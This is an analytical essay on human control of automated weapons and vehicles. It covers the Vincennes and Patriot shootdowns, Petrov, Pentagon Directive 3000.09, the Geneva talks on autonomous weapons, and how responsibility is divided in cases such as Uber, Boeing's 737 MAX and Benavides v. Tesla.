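Missile defence also suits automation because few harmless objects fly so fast and so low towards a ship. A weapon programmed to fire only at such objects will rarely hit a person.

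### The modes of Aegis

The US Navy first took Aegis to sea in 1983. The two modes that Inagaki describes are the most automatic of four, according to *Army of None* (2018), a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre:

- **Manual:** the crew do most of the work between detecting a contact and launching a missile.
- **Semi-automatic:** the computer does more of that work, and a person decides whether to fire.
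- **Auto SM:** the computer prepares the whole engagement, but a person still has to act before it fires.
- **Auto-Special:** the ship fires at any contact that meets certain conditions unless someone stops it.

The ship's officers set those conditions, known as doctrine statements. A statement might cover any contact that approaches from a particular direction, below a set height and above a set speed. The officers know the local airline routes and the enemy's weapons, which the engineers who built Aegis could not have known. But the officers still have to write each statement before they see the attack. The crew can also turn a key that prevents any launch.

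### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Airbus A300 was climbing along its usual route to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off the Vincennes hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

A person made the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered and reported:

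| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, of a kind linked with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height shortly before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

Fogarty concluded that stress, focus on the expected threat and unconscious distortion of the data had misled the crew. Somebody had called the contact an F-14 early on, and later reports fitted that label. The operator who reported a military signal had probably picked up another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The displays didn't help, because the large screens in front of the officers did not show height. Operators had to read changing numbers on a small screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing.

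The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the contact, while also fighting the gunboats. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

Conditions written for sea-skimming missiles would have left the airliner alone, since it was far too high and too slow. Conditions broad enough to catch an attacking fighter might not have. How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what else the contact could be. Let p be the probability that it is an attacker, L the number of people who die if the crew let an attacker through, and A the number who die if they shoot down something harmless. Firing costs fewer lives on average only if

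p > A/(A + L)

If holding fire could kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and firing could kill 290, the crew should be at least 89% sure the contact is hostile before firing. If the contact could only be a missile or a friendly jet with two people on board, 5% would be enough. The formula assumes that the attacker always hits and counts every life equally, but it shows why a firing threshold that makes sense against missiles is far too low near an airline route.

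### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot, a ground-based system, made the opposite error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its software misclassified two allied aircraft, and its operators didn't stop the launches.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no working link to a headquarters that could have checked the contact. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

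The board noted that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew, and they had no way to tell which it was.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the software mistook the plane for a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The person supervising had lost track of what the system would do next.

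In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record. It counted nine attacks by Iraqi ballistic missiles, all of which Patriots had engaged, and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It said the system's largely automatic operation suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but that Iraq was not such a war.

Even if the designers have estimated the software's accuracy correctly, a crew can't judge how far to trust an alarm without also knowing the proportion of missiles to friendly flights. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. In Iraq it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so about four in five alarms would have been wrong. In a war with 1,000 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, 96% of its alarms would be right.

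No general instruction to trust or distrust automation would have prevented both errors, because the Vincennes crew should have relied more on their system's data and the Patriot crews less on their system's classifications. Another source of information might have prevented them. The Vincennes crew needed someone to reread the aircraft's height aloud, and the first Patriot battery needed a radio link.

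### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet missile-warning satellites. The computer signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Soviet investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

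Petrov, whom people often cite as proof that a human must have the last word, had several minutes to think. He also had a knowledge of strategy that the computer lacked. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and ground radars would have detected a real attack before it landed. Neither Petrov nor the computer could launch anything, so nothing would happen if he hesitated.

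A ship's crew facing a supersonic missile have none of these advantages. Petrov's case is better evidence against connecting a warning system directly to nuclear weapons than against an automatic gun on a frigate. He later said he was only about half sure, and most of what is known about that night comes from his own account. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and nobody knows how his superiors would have responded.

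### A study of 28 air-defence systems

Single accidents don't show how far automation has changed the crew's job in general. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) looked for this change across air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems from around the world, then studied in detail four that had shot down the wrong aircraft: the Vincennes's Aegis, the Patriot, and the systems that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

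Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks in air defence, operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them. Bainbridge had described the same change in industry, but an air-defence operator may suddenly have to judge a complicated classification faster than any person can. Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" both because operators can't deliberate in a particular case and because control has come to mean less over the decades.

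Their boldest claim is that armed forces shaped norms, the shared ideas of what is acceptable, by operating these systems for decades. A few seconds of supervision came to seem normal, though no government had announced that it was enough and diplomats were still discussing how much control to require. Accidents led to changes in tactics, but not to any broader doubt about adding more automation.

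The four cases are good evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed. The claim about norms is harder to establish. Armed forces may have accepted a smaller human role because missiles became faster, without changing their minds about what would be ideal. Even then, the next designer can cite existing practice as a precedent, which is the result that worries Bode and Watts.

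They propose three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. They consider these conditions more important than control exercised earlier, during design. Some people who favour judging control over the whole system disagree. Taken strictly, the conditions would rule out automatic defence against the fastest missiles, because nobody can question a classification in the 17 seconds available in the example above. A navy that adopted them would have to accept more losses like that of the Stark or keep its ships out of range.

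### Directive 3000.09

American policy makes an exception for this kind of defence. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

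A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Engineers must test it against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

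A weapon can skip the senior reviews if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can therefore step in.
- It attacks objects, not people.
- It defends a base with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.
- It is there to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning sudden or massed ones.

A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot all fit the general description. The exemption makes sense given how few seconds there are to respond, but the Patriots that killed three allied airmen would also have met its conditions. Supervision and a limit to "objects" did not help when the software misidentified the object.

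On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste and asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily built system into killing them, a danger that accident statistics can't capture.

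The exemption describes an operator who watches and can intervene, which is known as being "on the loop". Responding to the debate, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each attack.

Other Pentagon documents point towards a smaller human role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. Its planners expect AI to start actions that people now start, while people monitor it. They write that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but they also warn against relying too much on AI.

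Congress has considered putting parts of the policy into law. A Senate bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement but, like the directive, it doesn't define "appropriate". The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

There is also some doubt about how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten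 projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if weapons are to rely on their designers' judgement instead of the operator's, somebody has to check how they perform in service.

### The argument from speed

Automatic fire is easy to justify in missile defence, and the current argument is about extending it to attack. Supporters say that waiting for human review is a disadvantage the enemy may not have. Suppose two weapons detect each other at the same moment and each shot destroys its target 70% of the time. If one fires at once and the other waits for approval, the second gets to fire in only three duels out of ten. In the other seven it is destroyed before approval comes, and more careful judgement can't make up for that.

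Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, report that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on a radio link, and if the enemy jams it, they drift off or crash. A commander may then have to choose between a drone that finishes the attack alone and one that does nothing. A single strike can also occupy three to six people. Bondar and Mande argue that no army could operate thousands of drones this way, and that software therefore has to take over much of the work, eventually including the choice of targets.

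They also think waiting carries its own risk, because Russian forces learn from every engagement while Americans deliberate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar case on 30 September 2026, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He said the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

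This is a strong argument, but much of it doesn't depend on having only seconds to decide. Jamming cuts off the operator however much time there is, and the pilot shortage is about how many pilots there are. Bondar and Mande are also inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's weapons are. They write that nobody has fielded a drone that works alone from start to finish, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

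Cyber defence fits the argument from speed better. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, at first doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable ones within ten minutes, too fast for a committee to approve each response. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to cyber operations. Automatic defence is easier to accept here because software that wrongly blocks a connection can usually restore it, whereas a missile can't be recalled after it hits. But a mistake can still cause very widespread damage. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software from the company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers before its engineers could withdraw it. Software that struck back at the apparent source of an attack would be even more dangerous, since attackers often work through other people's computers.

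### The argument against fast approval

Opponents reply that most attacks, unlike most missile defence, have no natural deadline. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the chatbot Claude to help identify about 1,000 targets, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. That averages one every 86 seconds across the whole campaign, but ten teams sharing the targets could have spent more than 14 minutes on each. Unlike the captain of a ship under fire, commanders who want more time for each decision can add reviewers or attack fewer targets.

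One American strike early in the war hit a school in the city of Minab, beside a naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. The reported cause was outdated data that labelled the school as a military site. The available accounts don't establish whether AI chose the target. A building doesn't move, so someone could have spent several minutes checking it, but a person who sees only the label will approve the strike no matter how long they have. Some targeting experts want more automation for this reason, such as software that compares each target with public maps and alerts a person to review it if they disagree.

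In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a different case against leaving the decision to machines. In 2009 he authorised fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and the fire wounded two of his own men. He thinks AI might have noticed a contradiction and warned him. He still wants a person to decide because software only matches patterns, and in close combat a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

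His example doesn't quite support his conclusion, since a person made the error with the best information available, but it does support his preference for a machine that questions the human. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or in orderly airspace, where he considers targets easy to tell apart. However, the Vincennes and the Patriots were operating in such places. Aircraft are easy to detect there, but detecting an aircraft doesn't establish who is in it.

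Speed can also turn one error into many. A nervous gun crew fires at one aircraft, but a fault in shared software can make hundreds of weapons fire at once. The enemy's automatic systems may then fire back before anyone on either side has understood the first shot. Scharre compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. A five-second automatic pause on one exchange helped to stop the fall. Armies at war have no equivalent of an exchange to impose such a pause. The comparison is only suggestive, because no war has yet escalated in this way.

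When an incoming attack leaves too little time for human approval, an automatic response saves lives that would be lost by waiting. The case for automation is much weaker when commanders set the deadline themselves, because they can change it. The hardest cases are drones that hunt vehicles behind a front line where jamming has cut the connection to the operator, who would otherwise have time to decide. Amoroso and Tamburrini's limits on area and time could make such a drone predictable enough, but only while civilians stay out of the area.

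### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed rules for these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop an agreement.

An expert group agreed on elements of a possible text in September 2026. In the last hours of that session, American and Russian negotiators got several safeguards removed, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. One would have required a person to verify any AI-selected target before a strike. Others would have required weapons to behave predictably and reliably. Strictly applied, the verification rule would have stopped a ship from using Auto-Special, although negotiators could have written an exception for missile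 defence like the American one. The crew of the Vincennes did try to verify their target, so such a rule would also need to ensure that people had enough time and information to verify targets properly.

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Members agreed to give the experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

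About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that Ukraine, which depends on drones as much as any country, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody could stop once started, so the ban would exclude nearly every weapon in this debate.

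The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people and to restrict the rest, regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

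Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single country can block them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be in a similar position if a neighbour outside it could fire without human approval.

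## Who answers for the outcome

In 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million in compensation for the people who died on Iran Air 655, without accepting legal liability. The Navy disciplined nobody on the Vincennes. The people who compensate victims may not be the people who are blamed. The American pilots' union wants responsibility to go with power, a principle that would also make designers answer for the limits they set.

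### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, an American engineer who studies how people work with machines, described a "responsibility-authority double bind" in the 1980s. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair. The user collects the data the program requires, then accepts or rejects its answer. Users who accept a wrong answer or reject a right one get the blame for the result, but they have little basis for choosing because the program did most of the reasoning.

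In 1987 Woods, Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett watched technicians use a program like this to repair a machine. Technicians who simply followed the program's instructions did worse than those who worked on the problem themselves and steered the program. Someone who had not followed the program's reasoning could make little use of a formal right to reject its advice.

The problem also exists where people do little until something fails. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Nuclear operators faced another version of the problem after Three Mile Island. Managers wanted them to follow written procedures closely but also to notice when one didn't fit, so an operator could get into trouble either for following a bad procedure or for departing from a good one.

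### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how the nearest operator can take the blame for an accident, even if that operator had little control over the technology. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

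The habit of blaming individuals for errors is older than automation. Woods and Cook recall in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne fired his assistant in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later traced such differences to systematic causes. Once people know how an event ended, they also tend to overestimate how obvious the right action was at the time.

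Elish studied a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so her work doesn't show how often blame is misplaced. Official investigators often spread blame more widely than newspapers do. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticised the training, the control room and the regulator as well as the operators.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. People usually hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because one of them could predict and control what it did. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do something that neither could have predicted.

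Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such choices, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death.

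One reply is that somebody still decided to use a machine they couldn't predict. That is convincing if the decision was reckless, but less so if the engineers tested the machine thoroughly and had good reason to expect it to save lives, because then a death might be nobody's fault. Such accidents already happen in ordinary life, and insurance can pay the victims without anyone proving blame. Insurance would not satisfy Sparrow, whose objection concerns the justice of killing rather than compensation.

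### The Tempe driver and Boeing

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

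Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had not been watching the road, but Uber's decisions about the car and its crew had made the crash more likely. A criminal court could consider those decisions when sentencing her, but it could not assign Uber a percentage of her guilt.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing, the builder, faced most of the legal consequences. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. About $1.77 billion of this was for airlines and $500 million for the victims' relatives. The charge concerned what Boeing employees had told the regulator about MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, and not the decision to make MCAS rely on one sensor.

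Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and said engineers had not told him how far they had expanded the software. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the settlement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then made a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion and asked the judge to dismiss the case, which he did in November 2025 over relatives' objections.

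Boeing paid for the decisions behind MCAS, but no individual was convicted. Knowledge of the danger was spread among many employees, and prosecutors would have had to prove what each one knew. Learning software did not cause this difficulty, since MCAS followed written rules that Boeing's engineers could read.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can divide responsibility in a way that a criminal court can't. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go 62. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

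The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, contains facts that help both sides. McGee, the driver, could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. He accepted that stopping was his job, and both parties agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds.

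But the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it did not sound an alarm or make an emergency stop. According to the manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on this one. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back in drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

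McGee's mistakes came mostly in the last minute, while Tesla had made its decisions months or years earlier. In August 2025 the jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $129 million, $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer work with juries.

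Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause because he had overridden the cruise control and no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" Letting drivers override the system can therefore also give a manufacturer a defence. McGee was choosing to speed, but his foot on the pedal was poor evidence that he wanted to drive through a junction he hadn't seen. The car had already given him five audible warnings for inattention on that drive.

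The victims' lawyers said the car needed three more features: software that restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product, so engineers aren't blamed for not knowing what they couldn't have known. Tesla said no car in 2019 had all three features. That is a good defense for leaving out braking for hazards outside the lane, which could also have caused more false activations. It is a weaker defense for leaving out the other two, because Cadillac had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver.

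It is harder to prove that those features would have prevented this crash. One of the victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot. The victims' case is that he reached for the phone because he trusted the car. Before the trial, the judge ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

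The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The victims replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

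The court may also reduce the damages. Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The trial judge applied that limit to the full $129 million in compensation, which allows the $200 million punitive award. Tesla wants the court to apply it only to the company's share of the compensation, which would cut the punitive award to about $127.7 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million.

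Holding a designer responsible also depends on records that the designer usually holds. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist. Tesla had argued after the trial that evidence about its handling of the data unfairly turned the jury against it.

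### Laws that move responsibility with control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle, before a crash happens, who is responsible. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can be prosecuted if the company gives false safety information. The user-in-charge still has to keep the car insured and be fit to drive.

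If the car asks the user to take over, the protection ends after a set period, even if the user hasn't touched the wheel. Drivers often have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic, so a short period would make them responsible for a situation they had only begun to grasp.

The Act would not have protected McGee or Vasquez, since both had the job of watching the road. But it also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

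Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

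That addresses Woods's double bind more directly than the British Act does, but Article 14 doesn't require that a person be given a minimum time to respond. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws, and the EU Act exempts military systems.

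### What each answer encourages

Responsibility is a good reason to give operators final control when they have time to use it. It would be unfair to punish a pilot for an outcome that a lock prevented her from changing. But if the emergency lasts one second, a legal right to intervene gives her no real power, so holding her responsible for the result would also be unfair. Designers had time to think, so it is fairer to hold them liable for what they could reasonably have foreseen. The operator can still have an override without being blamed for every failure to use it.

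These arrangements also change how people behave before an accident:

| Who answers | Likely effect on builders | Likely effect on operators |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | They add warnings and overrides, even ones nobody can use in time | They watch more carefully, or avoid the system |
| Builder only | They test more and restrict use, or drop the feature | They have less reason to pay attention |
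| Each according to fault | They fix dangers that a court would probably notice | They still have a reason to watch |
| Builder while the machine is in control | They may ask people to take over too early | They can rest, but must answer a request |

The share of the harm a company pays for can determine whether it has a financial reason to make its cars safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car will cause $200 of harm over its life, and a $30 design change would prevent $60 of it. The change is worth making, but a company that pays for none of the harm saves nothing by making it. A company that always pays a third of the harm saves only $20, which is less than the change costs, so it has no financial reason to make it.

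Now suppose the company pays its third only if a court finds the design defective, and the change would prevent that finding. Making the change saves about $67, so the company should make it. But if the company sees only a 40% chance that a court would find the old design defective, the expected saving falls to about $27, which is less than the change costs. Clear rules in advance or punitive damages afterwards could restore the incentive.

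The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such verdicts an "innovation tax". It points out that nobody claimed an ordinary car needed the three missing features, so Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving Autopilot out. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports the reply from lawyers who represent injured people, that liability rewards companies for building safer products.

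The Chamber is right that a company pays for crashes its system causes but gets no credit in court for those it prevents. That would be a serious problem for automatic emergency braking, which clearly reduces crashes. The argument is weaker for Autopilot's steering, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. A system that makes it easy for drivers to stop watching the road may also need safeguards that an ordinary car doesn't. The brief relies on legal argument and gives no figures for safety features that companies have abandoned because of lawsuits.

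Threatening operators with punishment has limits too. McGee knew he was responsible for the car, and he had ignored warnings for months. The threat may discourage someone from picking up a phone, but it can't keep their attention on an uneventful road for hours.

It can also make people hide mistakes that designers need to know about. In 1976 Charles Billings, who later set out the case for pilot authority, helped create a confidential reporting system at NASA. US regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Engineers can learn about a bad rule from these reports before it kills anyone.
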